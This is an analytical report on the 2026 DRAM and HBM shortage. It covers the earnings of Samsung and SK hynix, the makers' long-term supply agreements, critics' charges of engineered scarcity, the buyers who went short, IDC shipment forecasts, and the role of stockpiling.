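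HBM could take more wafers again in 2027. Futurum reports that Micron expects the HBM market to pass $100 billion that year, compared with about $35 billion in 2025. Li (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* that the high price of DDR5 gives SK hynix leverage to charge more for HBM4, since it can now profitably use the same wafers for DDR5. If HBM customers agree to pay more, HBM will again be the more profitable use of a wafer, and DDR5 buyers will have to match the higher price or lose supply.

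## What the makers' accounts show

Samsung and SK hynix earned record profits in both quarters around August 2026, and each forecast that it would ship more memory over the summer. Accounts of their earnings calls mention no halt in orders. But on July 30, Samsung said it could not meet every customer's request, so it was probably turning down some business. Critics partly blame the makers for the shortage because they have promised much of their future output to a few large customers and are adding capacity cautiously.

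### Two record quarters

The table gives the two South Korean companies' results in trillions of won. Samsung's results come from Kyal (2026) and 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*. SK hynix's second-quarter revenue comes from Ansari and Kyal (2026), in *SK Hynix postQ*, and its third-quarter results come from SK hynix's announcement (2026). Kim (2026), in *Samsung posts record $62 billion profit*, gives both companies' second-quarter operating profits but mistakenly calls SK hynix's profit its revenue.

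| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, revenue | 171.5 | 195.3 |
| Samsung, operating profit | 89.5 | 107.4 |
| Samsung, operating margin | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| SK hynix, revenue | 79.3 | 104.6 |
| SK hynix, operating profit | 60.5 | 83.3 |
| SK hynix, operating margin | 76% | 80% |

Samsung's margin is lower mainly because it also makes phones, televisions and appliances, a business that lost money in both quarters. Its chip division had an operating margin of 72% in the third quarter. Memory sales were more than five times those of a year earlier.

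Samsung's operating profit rose 20% in won between the two quarters, but about 30% in dollars because the won strengthened. The dollar figure rose from $62 billion to the $80.4 billion given in Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026).

Micron's quarters end about a month before Samsung's. In July, Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* put Micron's latest operating margin at 80% and estimated a 71% margin for Samsung's memory business. It attributed the gap to Samsung's new pay agreement with its union. TrendForce's market shares imply that Micron sold about $40 billion of DRAM in the third quarter.

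Most of the growth came from higher prices. In July, SK hynix told investors to expect about 10% more DRAM bits in the third quarter and a low single-digit increase in flash. Its revenue then rose 32%, so if it met those forecasts, its average price rose at least 20%. Samsung forecast a mid-single-digit increase in DRAM shipments. Counterpoint put the increase for the whole industry at about 4%, which suggests that other makers shipped roughly the same amount as before or that one of the two Korean companies missed its forecast.

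Companies that expected to ship more DRAM between July and September were not planning to stop deliveries. But they could have met those forecasts entirely by filling orders they already had.

### Requests the makers could not meet

"Despite our efforts to increase production, demand growth is outpacing our efforts," Samsung memory executive Kim Jaejune said on the company's July 30 call. He added that almost every customer wanted a long-term agreement and that Samsung could not meet all the requests with its available capacity, according to 董 in *三星电话会*. In *Samsung earnings call*, an investor's newsletter, Markos summarizes Samsung's policy as giving capacity to customers who make binding commitments to buy, while the rest wait.

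This is the closest either Korean company came to describing refused orders. A buyer without a contract who asked for more DDR5 the following week could easily have been told there was none to sell. But Samsung was discussing supply over several years, and it said it would reserve some capacity for customers without such agreements.

SK hynix went further on October 28, saying it had effectively sold all the DRAM and HBM it would make through 2029. This includes volume still under negotiation, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"*. The signed agreements cover a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and SK hynix said it would use the rest flexibly as the market changed. A new customer might therefore still get some memory, probably at a high price.

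In answer to a question about HBM, SK hynix also said that customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report this as a statement about HBM, but the headline of 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, applies it to demand in general. The figure does not measure unmet demand for DDR5, and some customers may have asked for more HBM than they needed.

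None of these accounts of the calls mentions suspended orders. This is moderate evidence against a general halt, which investors would have wanted to know about, but weaker evidence against a short pause for module makers. SK hynix certainly kept selling DDR5 that quarter. 杨 (2026) reports in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* that the company's server DDR5 sales grew sharply.

TechSpot's sentence about halted orders dates from the week after the autumn 2025 calls. SK hynix said then that a growing number of customers were placing advance orders for 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. A day later, Samsung predicted that demand in 2026 would exceed its supply even after it expanded, according to The Star's *Samsung beefs up advanced chip output after memory chip sales hit record* (2025). SK hynix, at least, was still accepting orders for later delivery while buyers complained that they could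 not get a price.

### Less than ten days of stock

In September 2026 the South Korean brokerage KB Securities reportedly estimated that Samsung and SK hynix had less than ten days' worth of finished chips. TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* took the estimate from Wccftech, which had found it in a translated Business Korea article about KB's report. TechRadar called the estimate a rumor.

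The estimate is believable because TrendForce also found record-low stocks of standard DRAM that quarter. TrendForce put stocks at 13 to 17 weeks in late 2024 and two to four weeks in October 2025, and a normal level presumably lies between those ranges. Ten days would be below both.

The companies' balance sheets can't directly confirm KB's number because reported inventory includes unfinished wafers. A maker could report a large inventory and still have almost nothing ready to ship. Some of the finished chips would also belong to orders awaiting delivery, so there could be almost none left for a new customer.

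### How the long-term agreements work

Memory makers used to negotiate most sales every month or quarter, which left them exposed whenever demand fell. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, describes the industry moving from its usual booms and busts toward contracted sales, at least for now.

The table compares the terms disclosed by the three largest makers. Samsung's terms come from 董's report on the July call and from 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*. SK hynix's come from 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*, and Micron's come from Burke and colleagues.

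| | Samsung | SK hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 14 customers | 16 agreements |
| Usual length | 5 years | 5 years | – |
| Money in advance | Large prepayments | Deposits | – |
| Price | Minimum price for mainstream products | Follows the market within an agreed range | – |
| Volume | Aims for 60–70% of capacity by 2030 | Over 50% of capacity in 2027 and 2028 | 20% of DRAM, a third of flash |

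Samsung and its customer can agree each year to extend their agreement by another year, which keeps the remaining term at about five years. By the end of July, Samsung had received about a quarter of the advance payments its customers had promised. SK hynix says its deposits ensure that purchase plans become real orders. The deposits should also discourage customers from padding their orders.

A minimum price protects the maker if prices collapse. Suppose the minimum for a chip is $20 and the market price falls to $10. The customer would then be paying twice the market price and would probably try to renegotiate. Large prepayments strengthen the maker's position because it already has some of the customer's money. Samsung has not disclosed its minimum prices, and as Markos points out, they could be low.

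Reserved volume can leave other buyers worse off even if total supply and demand stay the same. Suppose a maker produces 100 units of memory, its customers want 130, and it fills 77% of each order. Customers who want 60 units then sign agreements that guarantee all 60. The other customers still want 70 units, but only 40 remain, so they receive 57% of their orders. If the contract customers later need another 10 units and the maker serves them first, the others receive 43%.

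In October, Samsung said that customers with long-term supply agreements wanted longer extensions than it had expected and more volume in the years already covered, but that it had little capacity to spare (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중*). Phone, car and network equipment companies were also seeking agreements. Markos reports that AI developers had begun approaching Samsung directly because they couldn't get enough capacity through cloud companies.

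Samsung and SK hynix have disclosed volumes only for 2027 and later. These volumes help explain why buyers were told in August that little 2027 output was left. They explain much less about a shortage of DDR5 for delivery that month, although older agreements already covered part of 2026 output.

### Did the makers keep memory scarce?

The makers say AI demand grew faster than anyone can build factories. Samsung says a new plant takes more than three years to start production, so a company would have had to approve one by the summer of 2023 for it to be producing by August 2026. Memory prices had collapsed by then. SK hynix reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won for 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion. Few boards would have approved a large new DRAM factory in those conditions, and the makers cut production and investment instead.

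Burke and colleagues, who run the hardware site Gamers Nexus, don't dispute the AI demand, but they argue that the makers have used it to replace an open market with large contracts for a few favored customers. As a result, consumers may never see the low prices that used to follow a boom. Samsung's remarks to investors support part of this argument. The company said that swings in consumer demand had caused the industry's repeated downturns and that more long-term orders would make its business steadier.

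The article also cites JP Morgan's view that the agreements leave makers much less able to respond to demand for memory in consumer goods. According to Burke and colleagues, smaller businesses that can't afford their own servers will end up renting from the cloud companies that bought up the memory.

Burke and colleagues overstate how much of their output the makers had committed to their largest customers by August. They write that the makers allocate 50–70% to their 5 to 16 largest customers. Samsung had signed five customers by the end of July, but its 60–70% was a plan, which it later described as a target for 2030. Micron's agreements covered only a fifth of its DRAM.

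The critics' case is stronger on future supply. 권 and 박 report that SK hynix plans to finish the outer structures of its new factories early, but to open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Markos describes Samsung as taking the same approach, installing machines after contracts are signed, and writes that it is using scarcity to select its customers. His account is close to the critics', but as an investor he approves, because the approach makes another glut less likely.

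The makers also have plenty of money to build with. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026. In July it expected to invest somewhat less than 50 trillion won in factories and equipment that year, about half that amount. Samsung's capital spending in the second quarter was 14.1 trillion won, almost a third below analysts' expectations, while its free cash flow was 91 trillion won.

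The makers can reply that more investment in 2026 would have come too late to produce more DDR5 by August. They are also raising their spending. Samsung plans to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about 91% of it in chips, and SK hynix says its spending will rise considerably in 2027. SK hynix and Micron argue that HBM and the shrinking gains from finer circuits limit how much supply new investment can add. This limit results partly from what the makers choose to produce, but the technical limits are real.

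Micron's decision to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, is the critics' clearest example. Low profits on consumer memory are unlikely to have been a lasting reason, since Micron's phone and PC unit was earning a higher margin than its cloud unit by the following summer. The closure shows that Micron preferred large customers, but it did not reduce the supply of chips, because Micron could still sell them to other companies. Home PC builders lost a supplier that made its own chips, and had to rely more on module makers that were also short of chips.

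Samsung is moving DDR5 module and SSD assembly to contractors. Ubergizmo presents this as an attempt to protect the PC market. Dreamtech is converting a plant in India to assemble more than 50 million memory modules a year, and Hanyang Digitech is expanding in Vietnam. SFA Semicon in the Philippines is receiving DDR5 assembly and testing machines from Samsung's Onyang site. The move frees production lines in South Korea, which Samsung is converting to HBM packaging. Samsung is also building another HBM facility at Onyang for about 6 trillion won.

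The move should keep Samsung's module production going, but it adds no DDR5 chips, which are what the industry lacks. Dreamtech can assemble 50 million modules only if Samsung sends it enough chips. The extra HBM packaging could even reduce the supply of DDR5 by letting Samsung use more of its wafers for HBM. The move is a sensible way to organize production, but it is weak evidence that Samsung is especially concerned about PC buyers.

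The industry's past makes suspicion of collusion understandable. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. A later American lawsuit accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly limiting supply in 2016 and 2017, but the courts dismissed it because competitors can make similar decisions without an agreement. The same difficulty applies now, because each company can see from the others' public statements that they are expanding carefully, and can do the same without a secret arrangement.

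Industry shipments grew while prices rose, so on this evidence the makers did not cause the 2026 shortage by withholding memory. But they decided which customers would bear most of the shortage, and their caution about installing machines could prolong it.

### Why memory shares fell in July

While buyers worried about a shortage, investors worried that the makers would build too much. Samsung's shares fell 9.6% after it published preliminary second-quarter figures, and Morningstar took the fall as a sign of concern about smaller price increases. SK hynix's shares fell more than 9% on July 29 despite its record profit.

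SK hynix's revenue was only 0.8% below analysts' expectations, but revenue from conventional DRAM was 9.7% below. The company shipped slightly more of this memory than analysts expected, so its average price must have been lower than they expected. They had probably assumed that the price would follow the market more closely than SK hynix's contracts allowed. Markos makes a similar point about HBM, which the company sells under yearly contracts. He reports that DRAM prices rose about 30% that quarter at SK hynix and around 45% at Samsung, where conventional DRAM makes up a larger proportion of sales.

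Spending plans added to the concern. SK hynix had just raised its investment forecast, and in June the two companies had announced plans for an 800 trillion won chipmaking center in southwestern South Korea. If AI spending slowed before those factories opened, the industry could have another glut. Investors were also watching China, where CXMT had made a strong stock market debut and a state-owned company was reportedly mass-producing advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers. Son In-joon, an analyst at Eugene Securities, wrote that investors were turning their attention from short-term earnings to whether the boom could last.

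According to Kyal, Samsung's shares soon recovered after strong results from Amazon and Microsoft reassured investors about AI spending, and SK hynix's shares rose almost 11% on the day of its third-quarter results. The July fall is therefore poor evidence that the shortage was ending. Managers might still hesitate to build faster, however, because shareholders had just sold their stock partly over plans to expand.

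### New factories and the end of the shortage

SK hynix's M15X factory is the earliest significant addition, and Nam reports that it will reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The company plans to use it mainly for HBM4, so it may add little to DDR5 supply directly. The table lists it with the other main projects for which the makers have given dates.

| Factory | Maker | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
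| M15X, Cheongju | SK hynix | Full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| First factory at Yongin | SK hynix | Production begins to rise in 2027 |
| Former PSMC factory, Taiwan | Micron | Adds to DRAM supply in 2027 |
| First new Idaho factory | Micron | 2027 at the earliest |
| P5, Pyeongtaek | Samsung | 2028 |
| Second factory in Taylor, Texas | Samsung | Production by 2030 |

The Taylor factory may not make DRAM. Kim Jaejune announced it during Samsung's discussion of the memory shortage on the July call, and said construction would begin before the end of the year. But 권 describes Taylor as part of Samsung's contract chipmaking business, which makes processors for other companies. In October, Samsung said it was considering additional factories but gave no location or schedule. SK hynix is speeding up construction of M17 in Cheongju but has not announced when production will start.

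CXMT has more reason to expand quickly than the three largest makers, because it is still trying to win customers from them. Its share of DRAM revenue rose by six percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Burke and colleagues, who also point to resistance from the US government. Higher prices account for much of its revenue growth, as they do for its rivals. Still, if CXMT keeps adding capacity in a downturn, it could upset its rivals' plans for steadier prices. Chinese lithography machines would make it less dependent on foreign equipment.

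The makers have pushed back their forecasts for the end of the shortage. In July, Samsung expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, with little new capacity before 2028. *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026) reported this forecast on August 3. By late October, Samsung, citing market research firms, expected supply to remain tight during 2028 as well, and SK hynix predicted a shortage until 2030.

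Such warnings help the companies that issue them, because customers who expect years of shortage are more likely to sign five-year agreements and pay in advance. Samsung's October 2025 prediction for 2026 proved correct, but a forecast for 2030 depends on AI spending several years away. SK hynix expects the largest cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, and a much smaller increase would change the outlook considerably.

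Morningstar expected the market to turn in 2029, after large additions to capacity in 2027 and 2028. That date is more plausible than SK hynix's if the makers fill their new buildings with machines on schedule. But SK hynix has said it will adjust the pace to demand, so a slowdown in orders could delay the new supply buyers are waiting for.

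## Which buyers went short

In 2026, a buyer's access to memory depended mainly on its size and contracts. Cloud companies came first, and small manufacturers that bought from distributors, brokers or online sellers came last. Large buyers usually got memory, though at a much higher price, while some small ones went weeks without an offer. One of these, the module maker Exceleram, came closest to confirming a halt in sales around August, but it named no supplier. Buyers also worsened the shortage by stocking up before prices rose, which partly explains the later fall in PC shipments.

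### Cloud companies and server buyers

Large cloud companies secured memory furthest ahead. In June, *Nvidia's AI ramp deepens memory squeeze as cloud providers lock up supply* (Han, 2026) reported that these companies were reserving supply through 2028, while computer and module makers warned that they had less room to place additional orders. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that AI customers have tied up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity through supply agreements and orders.

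Even cloud companies were receiving only about 70% of their server memory orders in autumn 2025, and fill rates for server memory were still low in the third quarter of 2026. A cloud company can still build most of its servers with 70% of its order, while a small manufacturer can't ship anything if it can't get the one memory chip its product needs.

Signed contracts did not protect companies that buy finished servers. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 23 that server makers were raising prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed. The cost of servers with general-purpose processors and a lot of memory had tripled. That fits the rise in DDR5 contract prices. If memory made up half the cost of such a server, a fivefold increase in the memory price would triple the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3). Financial firms paid anyway because the computing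 power was worth it to them. A customer with a fixed budget would have had to buy fewer servers.

### Large PC and phone companies

The chip makers delivered the volumes they had agreed on with PC companies during 2026, but PC companies had trouble getting more. Some turned to CXMT in China. *The RAM Crisis Is Forcing PC Makers to Team Up* (Barr, August 5, 2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that HP, Asus and Acer were putting small amounts of CXMT memory into new laptops sold only in Asia.

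CXMT may not have had much memory left to sell either. In July, *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory* (Lee, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that orders already filled the company's schedule through the end of 2027. PC brands began rushing to buy from CXMT after signs that the US government might tolerate such purchases, including reports that Apple had tested CXMT's memory and lobbied for permission to use it. CXMT was about to list its shares at the time, so it stood to benefit from reports of a full order book.

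Large PC companies still shipped far fewer machines. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that worldwide PC shipments fell 20.1% in the third quarter, or by about 15.8 million machines. The three largest makers accounted for 11.6 million of these, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. That is almost three quarters of the decline, although the three normally sell only about 60% of all PCs. This doesn't prove they had worse access to memory, because they may have had more unsold stock than their smaller rivals. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) shows that manufacturers were earning more from fewer, more expensive machines.

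The advantage of size is clearer in phones, although they use low-power DRAM instead of DDR5. According to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), Apple's shipments rose 14.9% in the second quarter and Samsung's rose 8.1%, while Xiaomi's fell 26.4%. IDC's Francisco Jeronimo attributed Apple and Samsung's success to securing supply early and selling expensive phones, in which memory is a smaller part of the cost.

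The second reason is the cost of memory, not access to it. IDC says memory costs rose nearly 300% in a year and now make up more than 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones. Suppose such a phone has $100 worth of parts, including $65 of memory. A year earlier the memory would have cost about $16 and all the parts about $51, so the total has almost doubled. In a premium phone with $400 of other parts, a rise in the cost of memory from $25 to $100 would increase the total by only 18%. IDC found that Xiaomi was deliberately selling fewer cheap phones to protect its profits, so its decline is weak evidence that it could not get chips.

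### Module makers and distributors

Steffen Eisenstein, vice president of product at Exceleram, a small buyer, said in September that the company sometimes went weeks without an offer for the chips it needed (Wilson, 2026, *Exceleram warns RAM shortage is still escalating*).

Those weeks could easily include part of August. Eisenstein is also a named source at a named company, unlike most people who have described the shortage. But he did not say which chips he meant or who had stopped offering them, and Exceleram may buy through brokers or distributors instead of directly from Samsung or SK hynix. His account is fairly good evidence that some module makers could not buy the chips they wanted that summer, but weaker evidence that a South Korean maker had stopped taking orders, because a pause in quotes or a used-up allocation would have looked the same to Exceleram.

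The company profited little from the high prices because its stock was gone by early 2026 and, unlike Apacer, it had no older memory to sell. Its sales dropped sharply, and some of its customers gave up assembling PCs. It saw no point in looking for new resellers, so it canceled its booth at Computex, a large trade fair in Taiwan. Demand recovered slightly in the second and third quarters.

The Japanese distributor that turned away new customers is a clearer case of refusal, but it dates from the autumn. Wang reported it on November 3, citing the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, and linked it to AI data centers' demand for the conventional DRAM used in PCs. The distributor, not a chip maker, refused the orders. A company it turned away could truthfully say it was unable to order DDR5, even if the South Korean makers were still delivering to the distributor every month.

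### Small device makers and home PC builders

Small manufacturers usually got memory, but on poor terms. *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, September 25, 2026) reports that the German laptop company Schenker was paying six times as much for DDR5 laptop modules as it had 12 months earlier. Schenker raised its laptop prices as a result. German shop prices for DDR5 had risen about fivefold by August, so buying as a business evidently gave Schenker little protection from the increase.

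In July, Framework, which makes repairable laptops, changed configurations and raised the prices of laptops on preorder, according to *Framework Warns It Can No Longer Absorb Surging Memory Prices* (Lilly, 2026). The cost of LPCAMM2, a replaceable low-power memory module, had more than doubled.

By late November, Purism, a small maker of Linux phones and laptops, was buying memory chips on eBay in lots as small as five, according to *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips* (Pritchard, 2026). A phone with its memory soldered to the circuit board may need only one chip, so five can be enough to finish several orders, though they would not fill an ordinary 16-gigabyte DDR5 module, which takes eight.

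Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* reports that small laptop and phone makers buying this way have to test for fake chips. Memory makes up 60% of the cost of materials for one of them, the Dutch phone company Fairphone.

Pine64, which makes inexpensive Linux phones, tablets and single-board computers, stopped production in August 2026. *PINE64 pulls the plug on Linux devices because of AI boom* (Sneddon, 2026) reported the decision on August 19, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Pine64 halts all Linux hardware manufacturing through at least mid-2027*, the halt will last most of a year or longer. *RAM And EMMC Prices Are So High* (List, 2026) attributes it to the prices of memory and of eMMC, the basic flash storage in cheap devices. Pine64 is a memory customer, not a memory maker that stopped selling, and its products use low-power memory rather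 than DDR5.

People who build their own PCs are last in line, because the chip maker, module maker, distributor and shop each decide whom to supply before a module reaches them. Shops still listed DDR5 kits throughout August. The shortage mostly meant that home builders paid about $400 for 32 gigabytes that had once cost $72.

### Fewer phones and PCs, at higher prices

On August 26, IDC forecast that smartphone shipments would fall 16.7% in 2026 and that the average price would rise 27.6% to $581 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). In December, it revised the forecast to a 14% drop in shipments and a 28.7% rise in the average price, to about $585.

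| Date of IDC forecast | Phone shipments in 2026 | Average phone price in 2026 | PC shipments in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | −12.9% | – | −11.3% |
| May | −13.9% | $550 | – |
| August | −16.7% | $581 | – |
| December | −14% | about $585 | −13.9% |

IDC now expects about 30 million more phones to ship in 2026 than it did in August, but it cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million, to 953 million, so the smaller decline for 2026 is not a sign of relief. Third-quarter phone shipments had already fallen a record 22%, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

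IDC expects PC shipments of 255 million in 2026 and 227 million in 2027, which would be the lowest total since 2005. After the first quarter, when it still forecast an 11.3% decline in shipments, IDC expected the average PC price to rise 18.3% in 2026. Gangwar reports that IDC expects another 15.7% rise in 2027. Together, the two increases would make the average PC 37% more expensive in 2027 than in 2025.

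Average prices rise faster than the price of any one model when the cheapest models disappear. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 285 million in 2026. Subtracting these from the totals leaves about 740 million phones at $200 or more in 2025 and about 800 million in 2026. The whole decline is therefore in phones under $200, though some left that group only because their makers raised the price past $200.

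IDC attributes most of the decline in phones to the memory shortage but doesn't give a percentage. In May, IDC (2026) called the shortage "the dominant force" but said it was no longer the only one. IT Brief Australia identifies the second cause as the war between the United States and Iran, which raised oil and transport costs. Between February and May, the decline forecast by IDC grew by only one percentage point, from 12.9% (IDC, 2026) to 13.9%, and the worsening memory shortage accounts for part of that increase. The war therefore seems to have been a minor cause, at least in IDC's model.

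The memory shortage explains less of the fall in PC shipments, because many customers had just replaced their PCs. Japan is an extreme example. TechNews' *記憶體飆漲 日本今年度 PC 出貨量恐暴減近 4 成* (2026) reports a forecast by the Japanese firm MM Research Institute that PC shipments there will fall nearly 40% this fiscal year, after rising 30% to a record the year before. Returning to the level before that rise would mean a 23% fall (1 ÷ 1.3 = 0.77), so more than half of the forecast decline could come from the end of the replacement boom, and the rest from higher prices.

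### How buyers adapted

Many manufacturers used less memory or simpler designs. IDC found that phone makers repackaged older models and returned to 4G versions to keep some phones below $200. Smaller companies redesigned their products, and server customers put less memory in each machine. These choices reduce demand for memory but don't end the shortage for anyone, because each user gets a less capable device.

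Others went back to DDR4. *Production of DDR4 memory and motherboards is restarting amid unprecedented memory shortages* (Roach and Alcorn, 2026) described the revival in June, when manufacturers gathered for Computex. But a week later, *DDR4 shortage tightens as Nanya capacity fills and prices climb* (Han, 2026) reported that Nanya's large shareholders and customers were already claiming its limited third-quarter output. New DDR4 also cost at least as much per gigabit as DDR5, so a new DDR4 motherboard mainly helps someone who can reuse old modules or buy them second-hand.

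IDC found that shortages of cheap PCs early in the year led some customers to buy tablets, whose prices depend less on the cost of memory.

A small business can also rent computing power from a cloud company instead of buying a server. The cloud company still has to buy memory, but the total needed can be lower when several customers share a machine that each would have left idle for much of the day. The business also benefits from the cloud company's better access to memory, but it has to keep paying rent.

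Many industrial companies can't switch so easily, because they must test a new part thoroughly before they can rely on it. They are left with higher prices and longer waits. In July, *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) forecast both for industrial systems, servers and consumer devices.

### Double orders and stockpiles

Duplicate orders can make a shortage look much larger than it is. Suppose ten companies need 100 modules each and the suppliers have 900 to sell, enough to fill 90% of the real demand. If every company orders 100 modules from each of two suppliers, the suppliers receive orders for 2,000 modules and can fill only 45% of them. Once deliveries improve, the companies cancel their second orders and demand appears to fall by half.

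Buyers have no reason to advertise duplicate orders, so most of the evidence for them is indirect. In October 2025, Exceleram received larger orders as its customers realized that a shortage was coming. That same month, four American cloud companies asked Micron for as much memory as it could deliver. Some of these orders may have been duplicates, but a company might also have ordered more because it wanted to fill its warehouse. In 2026, deposits and advance payments made duplicate orders expensive for customers with long-term agreements. Smaller companies could still ask several distributors for the same chips.

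There is much better evidence of stockpiling in 2026. PC shipments grew 3% in the first quarter because buyers wanted to get ahead of price increases, according to IDC. *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reported that PC makers were still bringing inventory forward as far as they could in the second quarter. In the third quarter, sellers had to clear the machines they had accumulated, and IDC's Jitesh Ubrani said they were worried about holding too many.

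The 20.1% fall in the third quarter therefore exaggerates how much the market had shrunk by then. Over the first three quarters, the market shrank about 8% by IDC's figures, from 216 million PCs to 200 million. But IDC's forecast of 255 million for the year leaves only about 55 million for the fourth quarter, 31% fewer than a year earlier. After the first quarter, IDC had expected a fall of up to 20%. Earlier stockpiling can hardly explain all of the fourth-quarter decline, so high prices and scarce parts were probably causing more of it by then.

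Cloud companies may be stockpiling too. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports that data center operators have in some cases secured chips before they had the electricity or buildings to use them, so some of the memory they bought may be in storage.

Resellers can also make memory look scarce in shops. Some use bots, programs that watch retailers' websites and buy underpriced goods before ordinary customers can. A popular kit may then look sold out, but it soon returns to the market at a higher price. This changes who gets the memory and what they pay, but it doesn't reduce the supply. It can't explain the higher contract prices that cloud companies and PC makers pay.

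The makers' very low inventories mean that customers must have accepted delivery of nearly everything the makers produced. Duplicate orders alone therefore can't explain the shortage, because an order doesn't reduce inventory until chips are delivered. But customers may have stockpiled some of the chips rather than used them.

If every buyer added four weeks of stock over a year, purchases would exceed use by about 8% (4 ÷ 52), which could raise prices considerably in a market that was already short. But buyers can't keep adding stock at that rate for long, because it ties up money and storage space. Pritchard reports that some PC makers were cutting back memory purchases by late November. Contract prices were still rising a year after the shortage began, which suggests that most of the demand came from companies that needed the memory.

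### What buyers' accounts can show

Many companies that buy memory, like those that make it, benefit when their customers order sooner. When Schenker announced higher prices, it warned that supply would stay tight through 2027. In June, a Lenovo executive said of the market that "it will never be like it was last year" (Killian, 2026, *Lenovo says the 'RAMageddon' is the new normal, outlines survival guide*). A customer who believes this has no reason to delay an order from Lenovo. IDC, whose clients include technology suppliers, advised people to buy a phone or laptop before the end of the year.

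Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of a shortage than these forecasts, which may still be right. Pine64 gave up most of a year's sales, Exceleram canceled its trade fair booth, and the Japanese distributor turned away customers. None of them had much to gain by pretending that memory was scarce or expensive.

Cloud companies and large PC makers negotiate directly with Samsung and SK hynix, so they would know if either had stopped taking orders, but they rarely discuss their contracts in public. The small companies that do speak publicly often buy through intermediaries and so can't tell whether a maker has stopped selling or a distributor has run out of chips.
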